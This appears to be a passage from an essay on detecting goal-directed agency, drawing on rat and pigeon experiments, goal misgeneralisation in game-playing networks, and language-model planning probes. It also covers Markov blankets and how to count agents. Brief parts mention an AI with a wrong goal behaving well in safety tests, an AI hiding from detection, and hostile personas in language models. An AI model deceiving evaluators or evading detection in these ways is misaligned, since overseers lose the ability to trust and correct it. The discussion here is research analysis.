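Each part of the design rules out an alternative explanation. If pressing had still produced food during the test, the rats could have learnt then that it led to food they now disliked. Without food, a rat could respond correctly only by combining two things it had learnt separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food makes it ill. These rats also had no chance to practise pressing less, whereas the imaginary subject in the last section could have picked up a new habit during its learning trials. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Later tests, in which the rats could earn food again, confirmed that the two aversions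 were about equally strong.

A negative result is harder to interpret. Heyes and Dickinson describe an experiment in which rats learnt to work for sugar solution while hungry and were then made thirsty. The switch changed how much they worked for the solution only if they had already tasted both it and food pellets while thirsty. Apparently a rat has to learn from experience what sugar solution is worth when it is thirsty. A researcher who didn't know this would see no change in rats without that experience and wrongly conclude that they had no goal.

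Heyes and Dickinson nevertheless warn against excusing every failure. People readily find purposes in a sunflower that turns towards the light, or in a mimosa that folds its leaves when touched. They argue that talk of animals' goals won't be credible until someone can specify what behaviour would count against it.

### From goal to habit

Rats can also pass the test and then fail it after more practice. In an experiment Christopher Adams reported in 1982, one group of rats earned 100 rewards by pressing and another earned 500. After he gave them an aversion to the food, the first group pressed less, but the second pressed as much as if the food were still good, as the law of effect predicts. So the better model of a rat's pressing may change from an agent model to a device model within a few weeks.

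The amount of practice only partly explains whether rats stay sensitive to a reward's value. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, 13 rats pressed a lever in separate trials, each of which began when the lever slid into the box. After one session, they pressed less for a food if they had just eaten their fill of it, but after six sessions they no longer did. By contrast, the rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* worked for alcohol, and after at least 100 sessions they still pressed less for it if they had just had access to alcohol than if they had just had access to sugar water. Some of these rats became more sensitive over time and others less.

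Dickinson and Pérez explain such differences by supposing that the effects of goals and habits on pressing add together. In their theory, a rat's belief that pressing brings food depends on how closely its rate of pressing has matched the rate at which food arrives. Early in training, a rat presses for a while and gets food, then wanders off and gets none, so the connection is obvious. A well-trained rat presses steadily, so it rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press, and the belief weakens. The theory also explains why having a choice of responses matters, because pressing one lever shows the animal what happens when it leaves the other alone.

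Researchers have struggled to produce the same change in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* notes that only one earlier method had succeeded with healthy volunteers. Pictures on a screen showed them which key would earn M&Ms and which would earn Fritos. Some volunteers trained for one session and others for six sessions over three days. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it, and went back to the keys. New attempts to replicate this result failed, as did experiments with a different task, for a total of five failures. One possible reason the different task failed is that the researchers simply told people which rewards had lost their value. Following such an abstract instruction may require people to think about their goals, which could hide any habit that training had created.

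These failures make it hard to use an overtrained group as a known example of a device when checking a test for agency. They don't show that all human behaviour is goal-directed, since people certainly have habits.

### When pressing no longer helps

While devaluation changes the value of the food, *contingency degradation* changes only how pressing affects its delivery. Suppose food arrives with probability 0.05 in any second when the rat presses, and never otherwise. The experimenter then adds free food with the same probability in every second without a press. A press is followed by food as often as before, so the simplest form of the law of effect predicts that the rat will keep pressing. But pressing no longer makes food more likely, so a rat that presses *in order to* get food should stop.

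Rats do press less under these conditions, but perhaps only because they are full or because the free food keeps them at the food tray. Experimenters can check this by training rats to make two responses, each for a different food, and then giving them one of the foods for free. A full or distracted rat should cut back on both responses, whereas a rat that knows which response earns which food should cut back mainly on the one whose food is now free.

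A harsher version of the test cancels the food whenever the animal responds. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learnt that a small visual signal came before food, and so pecked at the signal. They then made any peck cancel the food. The pigeon kept pecking until the signal no longer predicted food, and then the pecking died out. Because the pigeon had stopped pecking, food began to follow the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

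The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had defended a goal explanation of this kind of behaviour. They pointed out that an animal might reasonably go on believing in a response that works some of the time, as approaching a food bowl did on about 30 per cent of chicks' attempts in one experiment. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this doesn't fit the cycle, because the pigeon resumes pecking just after it has got food by *not* pecking. The rule "peck at whatever signals food" predicts both when the pecking stops and when it starts again, while "do whatever gets food" predicts neither. This is better evidence for a device than a rat's failure to respond to devaluation, because the device model makes a distinctive prediction that comes true. The pigeon is also a real example of a system that responds to a mechanism intervention in the wrong direction.

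### The wasp and the cricket

Natural selection can make a fixed response look sensible in an animal's normal environment. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that we can distinguish such a response from a truly sensible one only by testing the animal when its actions no longer have their usual results. The best-known example involves a digger wasp that stocks her burrow with a paralysed cricket for her young. She leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes in to check the burrow, and comes out to drag the cricket in. If somebody moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in the nineteenth century that one wasp did this forty times in a row. Philosophers and cognitive scientists, including Dennett, later used the story to illustrate behaviour that seems intelligent until somebody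 interferes with it.

Fred Keijzer criticised this use of the anecdote in 2013. Fabre had also seen wasps that dragged the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions, and later observers found that the wasps varied too. Most people who repeated the story left this out, so it became standard evidence for rigid behaviour that the wasps don't reliably show.

Even forty identical repetitions would tell us less than the story suggests, because they all test the same kind of situation, and a single clause covers them: "check the burrow whenever the cricket is at the entrance". It is also unclear what the goal model predicts. If something has just moved her prey, a wasp that wants a safe burrow may have a good reason to look again, and looking takes little effort. A better test would be to make checking take more effort, or make an intruder more or less likely, and see whether she adjusts.

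### Coins and keys

In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, a network ignored the moved coin and ran to the end of the level. The experiment was roughly a neural-network version of these animal tests, but it mostly compared one goal with another rather than with a detailed device model. In another of their games, a network had to collect keys and use them to open chests. During training there were fewer keys than chests, so every key was useful. When the researchers provided more keys than chests, the network kept collecting keys it could never use.

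Arghal and colleagues found a milder attraction in a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, which sometimes picked up a useless key in a maze with no door. They also gave it mazes with two equally short routes to the goal square, one of which had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs, whereas a walker with no preference would do so in about half. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress because it has learnt from a lot of text about games, and that the instruction to reach the goal square doesn't fully suppress this association. We would need something like devaluation to find out whether collecting keys is a second goal or a habit, for example telling the model that keys are poisonous and seeing whether it still moves towards them.

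### Does a language model do its best?

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tests whether language models use the abilities they have. Its four tasks involve building towers from three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest two-block tower it can. It can measure each block any number of times, but each reading is typically wrong by about 10 per cent. Averaging 16 readings would reduce the typical error to about a quarter of that.

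The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then used these errors in 10,000 simulations to calculate how tall a tower the model would build if it measured as carefully in the larger task.

Most of the eight Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic models tested in March and April 2025 performed below their own abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimetres, higher than any block could measure. When building towers, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were as reliable in a long task as when they only had to build. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower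 but no better than the others when it also had to plan one, which gave it a lower score.

The score compares each model only with random choice and with full effort, so it can't rule out a stimulus-response explanation of its behavior. The researchers met this problem when they tried using the number of measurements as a direct sign of persistence. Weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and repeated the same measurement, which would count as persistence. A low score is ambiguous too, because developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and it could be pursuing that goal very effectively while doing worse on the towers.

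One of their interventions resembles devaluation. They told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". The first prompt improved its towers and the second made them worse, although even with encouragement it didn't build as well as its abilities allowed. A goal model predicts this result if the prompts changed how much Gemini valued a tall tower. But Gemini would also behave this way if it had merely learnt that careless work tends to follow discouraging words. Newer systems have replaced all eight models tested, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

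### Editing a plan

Researchers can change a neural network's internal state directly, which is much harder to do with a rat. Bush, Chung and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network learnt by trial and error over 250 million moves, and it had no built-in component for predicting the results of its actions. Yet it seems to look ahead, and it plays better if it has to stand still for a few steps before moving. The rival explanation was that it had learnt a large set of rules of thumb that merely resemble planning.

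The network's activity has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers. Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called *linear probes*, to read from these numbers the direction from which the network would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to either. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, too few to work out a route by itself, and it did much better than a probe that looked only at the board. When they plotted the predictions as arrows on a whole board, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and became more accurate if the network had extra time before moving.

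To test whether the network used these routes, the researchers designed levels with a short solution, which the network normally chose, and a longer one. They added the activity pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the desired direction to one square at the start of the long route. They left the rest of the long route unmarked. An edit succeeded only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried random patterns of about the same size.

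| Layer edited | Network's own route (%) | Same, random pattern (%) | Box's route (%) | Same, random pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

We can turn these figures into predictive gains by comparing a model that predicts the edit's actual success rate with one that predicts the success rate of a random pattern. The first model gains 3.0 bits per level for the box's route in layer 3, but only 0.19 for the box's route in layer 1. The researchers made the 200 levels of each kind by rotating and reflecting 25 originals, so the evidence is weaker than 200 independent tests would give. The random patterns also worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from pattern to pattern. Without testing them, we might have credited the edited plan with changes that any large disturbance could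 cause.

These results are strong evidence that the stored routes guide the network's moves, but weaker evidence that it compares routes by their consequences. For the latter, Bush and colleagues rely mainly on examples in which the network seems to form a route, find it blocked and replace it. Some edits may also have succeeded without any replanning, because once the network had stepped onto the long route, continuing along it might have been enough. All the edits changed the routes and left the goal the same. The equivalent of devaluation would be an edit that made one target worthless, after which the network should reroute its boxes without any edit to the routes themselves.

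### Reading a map without being able to change it

Arghal and colleagues also trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from their language model's internal activity, recorded before the model began to reason. The probe labelled about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It was poor at finding walls, but even in the largest mazes it placed the goal less than two squares from its true position on average.

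A wrong move might mean that the model failed to pursue the goal, or that it pursued the goal but was mistaken about where it was. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these explanations, but the reconstructed maps allow a test. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate. To judge whether that is high, we would need the same figure for maps with the goal misplaced at random. Over all moves, the true maze predicted the model's behaviour slightly better than the reconstructed one, since 87 per cent of moves were correct for the true maze and 83 per cent for the reconstructed one.

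Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by allowing each map up to ten possible positions for the model and the goal, and counting a move as correct if it suited any of them. They take this as a sign that the model plans under uncertainty. That may be right, but the looser test was bound to improve the fit somewhat. If ten versions of a map each recommended one of four moves at random, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one recommended any given move. This is another case of over-attribution by searching, and a description-length penalty would count the information needed to specify which version was used.

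The researchers also tried to change the model's behaviour by replacing its internal activity with activity from a maze with a different goal or starting square. Replacing one layer's activity at the places in the text where they had read the maps had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced every layer at once, either where the model reads the maze or just before it answers. Replacing everything the model has computed about the maze is much like showing it another maze, so this adds little to a behavioural test. The maps may still matter, since the model could store the same information in several places. But so far we know only that the model contains this information, whereas we know that the Sokoban network uses the information found in it.

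### Could a lookup table do the same?

No behavioural test can distinguish a system from a table that lists its response to every possible history of inputs. Such a table for the Sokoban network would make the same moves as the network in every level, however we altered the board, but it would have no plan or goal. A similar table for a rat would even pass the devaluation test, because it would have separate rows for histories in which the food had made the rat ill.

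Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that if an agent makes the best decision after each of a sufficiently wide range of interventions, then in almost all cases we can reconstruct the causal structure of its environment from its decisions. If its decisions are only nearly the best, we can reconstruct the structure approximately.

A simple case shows how the proof works. Suppose cheese is on the right with probability *q*, which we don't know, and a mouse has to pick a side. We announce that we will move the cheese to the left with probability *m*, and otherwise leave it where it is. The cheese is then on the right with probability (1 − *m*)*q*, so the best choice switches from right to left when this probability falls to one half. If we see the mouse switch at *m* = 0.44, we can infer that *q* is about 0.9. Richens and Everitt use many such switching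 points to recover a whole network of causes.

Their proof uses only the agent's decisions, so it also applies to a table that lists them. It shows that the table must contain the information in a causal model, perhaps scattered over billions of rows, but not that any part of the table works like a causal model. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment it is deciding about. This is true of the mouse's guess, but not of Sokoban, where every push changes the puzzle.

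In practice, the best argument against a lookup table is how large it would have to be. Even on a board without walls, there are about 24 trillion ways to place the player, four boxes and four targets. The Sokoban network made only 250 million moves in training, so it can't solve new levels by looking them up in a record of its experience. Good performance in many unfamiliar situations makes a table very implausible, even without examining the network's internals. The network could still be either a planner or some other compact program, such as a collection of rules of thumb.

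Internal interventions help distinguish the planner from the table. In our maze of 100 cells, the planner stores its destination in 7 bits, and changing those bits redirects the walker from every cell. The table has no entry for the destination, so changing one row changes the move from only one cell, and sending the walker somewhere new could mean rewriting most of the table. A goal model therefore predicts that some small edit will change many responses, all in ways that suit a new goal. We can score that prediction on fresh data. The Sokoban edits partly confirm a prediction of this kind for plans, since marks on a few squares changed the route through a whole level.

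Internal evidence matters most when behavioural tests can cover only a small part of what a system might face. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong goal could behave well in a safety test because doing so serves that goal. It would then differ from a system with the right goal only in untested situations. Editing the stored goal could distinguish the two before such situations arose, if someone could find where the goal was stored.

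## Which boundary should be drawn, and how many agents are there?

Most of the tests so far start with a subsystem someone has already chosen, such as a rat in a box or a network playing Sokoban. When nobody has labelled the parts of a system, we first need a list of candidates, and several may pass the tests. A firm, its sales department and each of its salespeople may all seem to pursue goals, so we also need a rule for how many agents to count.

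### Screening off the inside

One common way to propose boundaries is to look for a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that screens off the inside of a subsystem from everything outside. Once we know the values of the blanket variables, the outside tells us nothing more about the inside:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket).

*Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* gives two examples of boundaries: a bacterium's membrane, and the sense receptors and muscles that separate a brain from external objects.

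The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988 to simplify calculations with many uncertain variables. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a version of Pearl's burglar alarm example. A burglar, a cat or a power surge can set off the alarm. John, a neighbour, phones when he hears it, but his tinnitus sometimes makes him call when it is silent. To predict whether John will call, we need to know only whether the alarm is ringing and how bad his tinnitus is, so these two variables are the Markov blanket of his call.

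In a causal diagram without loops, a variable's blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket of "movement in the house" is therefore the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because it can also set off the alarm, so if the alarm rings and there was no surge, something probably moved.

Looking for blankets can greatly shorten a list of candidates. Suppose twenty variables form a ring, each linked directly only to its two neighbours. If we consider only groups that two border variables separate from the rest, there are 340 candidates instead of about a million, and naming one takes 8.4 bits instead of 20.

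The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave blankets a larger role in his *free energy principle*, a mathematical framework that treats living things as if they were continually inferring the causes of their sensations. In 2013 he simulated particles that drifted in a fluid and influenced one another at short range. He took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and found that their blanket surrounded them like a cell membrane. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues argue in *The Markov blankets of life* (2018) that every living system has a blanket and that small blanketed systems can assemble into larger ones. They also suggest that we can think of anything with a blanket as at least a rudimentary agent.

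### The doctor's hammer

Bruineberg and colleagues object that Markov blankets can put the boundary in strange places. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, the leg kicks. The spinal neurons that move the leg can fire because of the tap or a command from the patient's brain. The tap and the command are two causes of one effect, so the blanket of the command includes the hammer, which is not part of the patient. If we also count the spinal neurons as inside the boundary, the hammer is still in the blanket, and so is anyone who moves the leg by kicking it.

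A more detailed model would remove the hammer by putting the tendon between it and the neurons. But then the boundary depends on how much detail we include, and we can always find a cause closer to the brain. Friston's simulation involved similar choices. He could have picked a different number of inside particles, and he counted only electrochemical influences, although the particles also exerted mechanical forces on one another.

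Bruineberg and colleagues also argue that the framework applies to too many systems to distinguish living or thinking things from the rest. Researchers have used it to describe the Earth's climate and the Watt governor, a spinning device that steadies a steam engine. Few people would call either a cognitive system.

Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that scientists can use blankets as a modelling tool without claiming that nature contains them. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, see a continuum between blankets as tools and blankets as real boundaries. Ramstead proposes comparing several models of an organism's boundary and keeping the one with the most evidence. This is close to a description-length test, since the evidence for a model is the probability it gives to the data. It is a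 good answer to the objection about model choice, but it only tells us where to draw a boundary, not whether a goal helps predict what crosses it.

Another reply strengthens the second objection. Some critics had argued that interesting systems often have no blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers that, according to recent proofs, essentially all systems with enough variables have one, if we allow "soft" blankets that leak a little. But if nearly everything has a blanket, having one is hardly evidence of agency. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) uses two models of systems that are not in equilibrium to question whether sparse connections produce blankets.

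A blanket also depends on statistics that can change with the surroundings. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) defines types of object by how their blankets behave over time, and notes that these types are therefore specific to an environment. In our heated house, the indoor temperature was 20 degrees every day. A constant is statistically independent of everything, so a blanket calculated from the winter's log would leave out the variable that the thermostat controls. We would find the connection only by overriding the boiler. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) similarly argues that loose definitions of blankets obscure the difference between observing and intervening.

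### Groups that carry their past forward

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, look instead for groups of variables that carry information from their own past into their future. Suppose two lamps swap states at every step. If their starting states are random, either lamp's present state gives 0 bits of information about its own next state, but the pair's present state gives 2 bits about the pair's next state, enough to determine it fully. By this standard the pair is a better candidate than either lamp.

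Adding variables to a group can never reduce this information, so on its own it would always favour drawing the boundary around the whole world. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, also points out that information about contents can't distinguish exact copies, because a complete description of one also describes the other completely. We can tell them apart by changing one and seeing that the other's future stays the same.

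Doubrovinski turns this into a definition that uses both description length and intervention. An earlier region *transmits* to a later one if two conditions hold. First, we can specify where the later region is in at most *k* bits, given the rule and the state of everything around the earlier region. Second, for at least three quarters of all possible changes to the earlier region, we can work out the change from the later region with at most *k* further bits. Two regions are *separated* if, for at least three quarters of the changes, the later region carries no more than *k* bits about the change.

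One of Doubrovinski's examples is a grid in which a cell is on at the next step if an odd number of its four neighbours are on now. A square pattern whose side *q* is a power of two becomes four copies of itself after *q* steps, one shifted in each direction. Changing a cell in the original changes all four copies, but changing a cell in one copy doesn't affect the other three. Doubrovinski proves that the original has by then become four individuals, and that the count stays at four over a range of the threshold *k* proportional to *q*², so it doesn't depend on a precise choice of threshold.

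Doubrovinski also proves that neither ingredient is enough alone, because two systems can produce identical records, and even respond to the same interventions, yet contain different individuals. The four patterns don't pursue anything, so this method, like a Markov blanket, supplies candidates that we still need to test for goals.

### A firm and its staff

These methods often propose boundaries inside other boundaries. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* accepts that an organism has "a near-infinite regress" of blankets within blankets. If we tested each blanket separately, we might find thousands of agents in one person, many accounting for the same behaviour.

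A description-length penalty suggests counting a further agent only if including it makes the total description shorter. We can describe a firm with two salespeople as one agent (the firm, which wants profit), as two agents (the salespeople, who each want a good income), or as all three. Suppose that each agent takes 12 bits to describe, and that we measure how many bits each description saves compared with device models of the same behaviour.

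| Agents described | Bits saved on the record | Bits to describe the agents | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| The two salespeople | 65 | 24 | 41 |
| All three | 70 | 36 | 34 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern should be common. The firm's goal already predicts most of what the salespeople do. Describing them separately takes 12 more bits and saves only 5, so the best description contains one agent.

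The firm normally divides a bonus equally between the salespeople, but now we arrange for each to receive a bonus only for customers won from the other. We let them learn about the change and record what they do. On this record, the description with two salespeople saves 90 bits and the one with only the firm saves 40. The net savings are 66 and 28 bits, so there are now two agents. Adding the firm as a third would be worthwhile only if the description with all three saved more than 102 bits.

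Other interventions could favour drawing the boundary around the firm. Suppose we replaced both salespeople and their successors kept the same customers and prices. The firm's goal might predict this, but the goals of the two who left would not. A fair test should therefore include both changes that divide the parts and changes that replace them.

All the descriptions also have to encode the same record. A model of the firm that predicted only total sales would have less to encode than a model of who sold what, so its smaller total wouldn't show that it was the better description. The flat figure of 12 bits is also a simplification. If the salespeople have similar goals, we could describe the second as "like the first, but based in the north". If that took fewer than 5 bits, the two salespeople would do better than the firm even on the ordinary record. So when the nets are as close as 48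 and 41, the number of agents isn't settled.

### A robot with the same goal

Kenton and colleagues encounter the counting problem in an *assistance game*, in which a robot helps a human whose preferences it doesn't know. The human knows what she wants and makes two decisions. The robot sees what she does and makes two of its own. All four decisions affect one utility that she and the robot share.

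The procedure's experiments would produce the correct arrows between mechanisms. But all four decisions connect to the same utility, so the procedure identifies one agent where there are two.

As a possible remedy, Kenton and colleagues suggest checking for *sufficient recall*. A single agent with a good memory can plan backwards. It works out the best last move for every situation, then the best move before that, so its rule for the last move doesn't depend on its rule for the earlier one. The human and the robot can't do this together, because what the robot should do depends on how the human signals her wishes, and how she should signal depends on how the robot will interpret her. This mutual dependence suggests that more than one agent is involved. But a forgetful person who leaves notes for herself creates the same dependence, so the test wouldn't be conclusive.

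Under our rule, treating the human and the robot as one agent isn't always a mistake. If we specify what is known at each decision, a model of one agent makes the same predictions as a model of two with the same goal, and the shared goal has to be written down only once. The second agent is worth describing only if some intervention affects one of them and not the other. For example, we could change what the human wants and prevent her from showing it. If the robot keeps working towards the old goal, a model with a single shared goal predicts its behaviour badly.

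### Splitting one agent into many

We can also start from a single agent and ask whether it contains others. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes it favours. An agent's welfare when an outcome occurs is the logarithm of the probability it gave to that outcome. They chose this measure because developers train language models to maximise the same quantity.

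*Logarithmic pooling* combines several agents into one. For each outcome, we raise each member's probability to the power of that member's weight and multiply the results. We then rescale so that the probabilities of all outcomes sum to 1. With two equally weighted members, this means taking the square root of the product of their probabilities, then rescaling.

Suppose two flatmates share dinner and both usually want pizza. They differ only in their second choice.

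| Dinner | First flatmate | Second flatmate | Logarithmic pool | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.041 | 0.05 |
| Soup | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.041 | 0.05 |
| Pizza | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.918 | 0.90 |

Each flatmate has an average welfare of −0.541 bits when choosing alone. The logarithmic pool raises this to −0.519 because it moves probability from the dishes they disagree about to the one they both like. The plain average lowers it to −0.601. Averaging is equivalent to letting a randomly picked flatmate decide, and Lee and colleagues prove that this can never benefit some members without harming others.

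They also prove that two agents with different preferences cannot both gain from pooling when there are only two outcomes. Suppose the flatmates choose pizza with probabilities 0.6 and 0.8, and the only alternative is soup. The pool gives pizza a probability of about 0.71. The first flatmate gains because pizza is now more likely, and the second loses because it is less likely. Both could gain only if the flatmate who chose pizza less often preferred pizza and the other preferred soup. With three or more outcomes, every member can gain, as in the table. But some sets of agents are incompatible, meaning that no choice of weights makes all of them better off.

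We could try to increase the number of agents by copying one, but pooling exact copies gives the same distribution again, so nobody's welfare changes. Lee and colleagues exclude this case by requiring every member to gain strictly. They add that slightly altered copies can't all gain either, which is too broad as a general statement. The claim rests mainly on the fact that small changes have to balance if the copies are to pool to the original. To a first approximation, their weighted gains then add up to zero, so if one gains, another loses. But all the copies can gain when the first-order effects are all zero. For example, if we reduce the flatmates' disagreement to 0.055 and 0.045, they are nearly identical, but each still gains about 0.0004 bits.

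Another of their theorems gives a stronger reason to avoid over-attribution. Any agent can be split into as many different subagents as we like, so the existence of a split is not evidence of what is inside the agent. Our counting rule doesn't favor such a split either, because the subagents pool to exactly the distribution we started with. They therefore predict the agent's choices no better than the single agent does, and they take more bits to describe. To support a split, we would need an intervention that changes one component and leaves the others alone.

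Lee and colleagues apply the theory to a reported effect in language models, in which training a helpful persona makes it easier to draw out a hostile one. They prove that if we give a helpful component more weight, keep overall behaviour close to what it was, and don't reduce the weight of similar components, then the weight of some opposed component must rise. They add that the components need not correspond to any circuit or persona that researchers could identify in a real model. The theorem would explain the effect if such components existed, but it isn't evidence that they do.

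### Following the importance

*Detecting agents and subagents* (Armstrong, 2015) proposes finding agents by their effects. Armstrong considers a snapshot of the world at the moment somebody switches on a superintelligent AI, and defines the agent as the part of the snapshot that it would be most valuable to know about or to change. To make "valuable" precise, he imagines a second agent that wants to gather resources. This second agent reads the whole snapshot but can pass only a limited amount of information to an active copy of itself. It would almost certainly mention the AI, because the AI is a dangerous competitor for those resources.

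A powerful subagent would show up as a sudden shift of importance from one place to another. Knowing about the subagent would also be strong evidence that something powerful made it, so knowing about both agents is worth less than the sum of knowing about each. The firm's figures overlap in the same way. The firm saves 60 bits and its staff 65, but together they save 70 instead of 125. Armstrong adds that we could tell whether the first agent still controls the second, because if it does, changing the first agent's goal would remain very valuable.

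An AI might try to hide by basing its behaviour on the positions of all the atoms in the solar system, which would make every atom important. Armstrong's answer is to imagine removing the AI. The atoms would then lose their importance, so that importance must have come from the AI.

One reader objected that this defines powerful things rather than agents, since it would be extremely valuable to know about an asteroid on course for the Earth but hardly valuable to know about a mouse. Armstrong had already accepted that anything the method wrongly picked out would at least be important, which is a reasonable compromise for someone worried about a dangerous AI. For our purposes, importance is another way to propose candidates, and it finds those that matter most first.

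### Can a group be an agent like its members?

Jan Kulveit argues in *Hierarchical Agency* that AI safety lacks a mathematical theory of agents made of other agents, such as companies and states. His informal test for such an agent is whether it is useful to take Dennett's intentional stance towards both the group and its members. He thinks a good theory would help with AI systems that contain competing objectives, and with people whose own values conflict.

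He wants the theory to use the same kind of object at every level. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would fail this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. He also wants the theory to represent goals and to describe conflicts between levels, such as a company gaining agency at its employees' expense. Lee and colleagues' theory meets the first requirement, since a pool of distributions is itself a distribution. It can also describe some conflicts, because Lee and colleagues prove that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its subagents loses. But most of their results use one distribution for both what an agent expects and what it wants, which makes it hard to describe someone who expects rain and wants sunshine.

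A reader of Kulveit's post offered a toy model in which the members of a group have intentions but the group doesn't. A choice counts as intentional if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best option. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip, and both flip. Each player's choice can be intentional, because a player who wants to match might believe that the other will somehow always do the opposite of a definite choice, so that only flipping gives a chance of matching. The pair's joint choice can't be intentional, because whatever the pair wants, some definite combination of heads and tails is at least as good as flipping.

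Other readers doubted that the approach would be useful for minds. One replied that we can model a person as several agents, but that the model isn't very useful, and that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. We can test the claim about usefulness because it is a claim about prediction. The diner in the earlier example wants to save money but orders dessert when the menu has a picture of it. One description has a single agent and the clause "gives in to pictures". Another has two subagents, one that wants to save and one that wants dessert. If the diner never orders dessert from a menu without pictures, the clause is enough. If he starts asking the waiter what desserts there are, the second subagent may improve prediction enough to justify its 12 bits.

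## Is agency a fact about the system or about the observer?

In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective internal matter about which an outsider can only make an educated guess. On the second, it is more like having style or talent, which depends partly on who is judging. Agency raises the same question, since whether a thermostat passes our tests for agency can depend on choices the observer makes.

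### Choosing a frame

Orseau and colleagues describe the probability that a system is an agent as subjective. They say it depends on what the observer already knows and on how efficiently the observer can work out an agent's best moves.

Differences in starting knowledge often matter little. Suppose one observer initially thinks the gridworld triangle is equally likely to be an agent or a device, while another gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an agent. After the goal-switching path, both will be almost certain it is an agent. After the short, straight path, the first will be 99.9 per cent sure and the second only 49 per cent, but a few more paths like it would bring them close to agreement. More data won't help an observer who can't work out the best route to a balloon, because that observer can't use the agent model.

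Abel and colleagues make a more general argument. They start from a definition that Xabier Barandiaran and others proposed in 2009, which gives four conditions for being an agent. They argue that we can't check any of the four without first making a choice, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*:

1. An agent has a boundary, but we can usually draw it in several places. Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. The boundary of a learning program might include its random-number generator and its whole neural network, or only the network's last few layers. Even which policy is best can depend on this choice.
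2. An agent is the source of its own actions. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, whereas a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its fall. To draw this distinction formally we need a causal model, and Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the model contains.
3. An agent has a goal. But we can find a goal for anything, as we did for the rock, unless we adopt a further principle such as simplicity or usefulness, and we have to choose that principle ourselves.
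4. An agent adapts. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh remarked in 1963 that every system is adaptive to something, so we have to say what we want it to adapt to. For example, a fixed rule that assigns an action to each situation adapts in the sense that its output varies with its input. It doesn't adapt in the sense that the same input always produces the same output.

Since an agent has to meet all four conditions, they conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame.

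The premises are plausible, but they don't show that the verdict on every system varies with the frame. Abel and colleagues assert the first and third premises for nearly all systems, the fourth for many and the second only for some. Even if each condition holds in some frames and fails in others, a rock may never meet all four in the same reasonable frame, and a person may meet them all in every reasonable frame. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work. They also suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict or explain, in which case the choice would not be entirely arbitrary.

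### Patterns nobody has noticed

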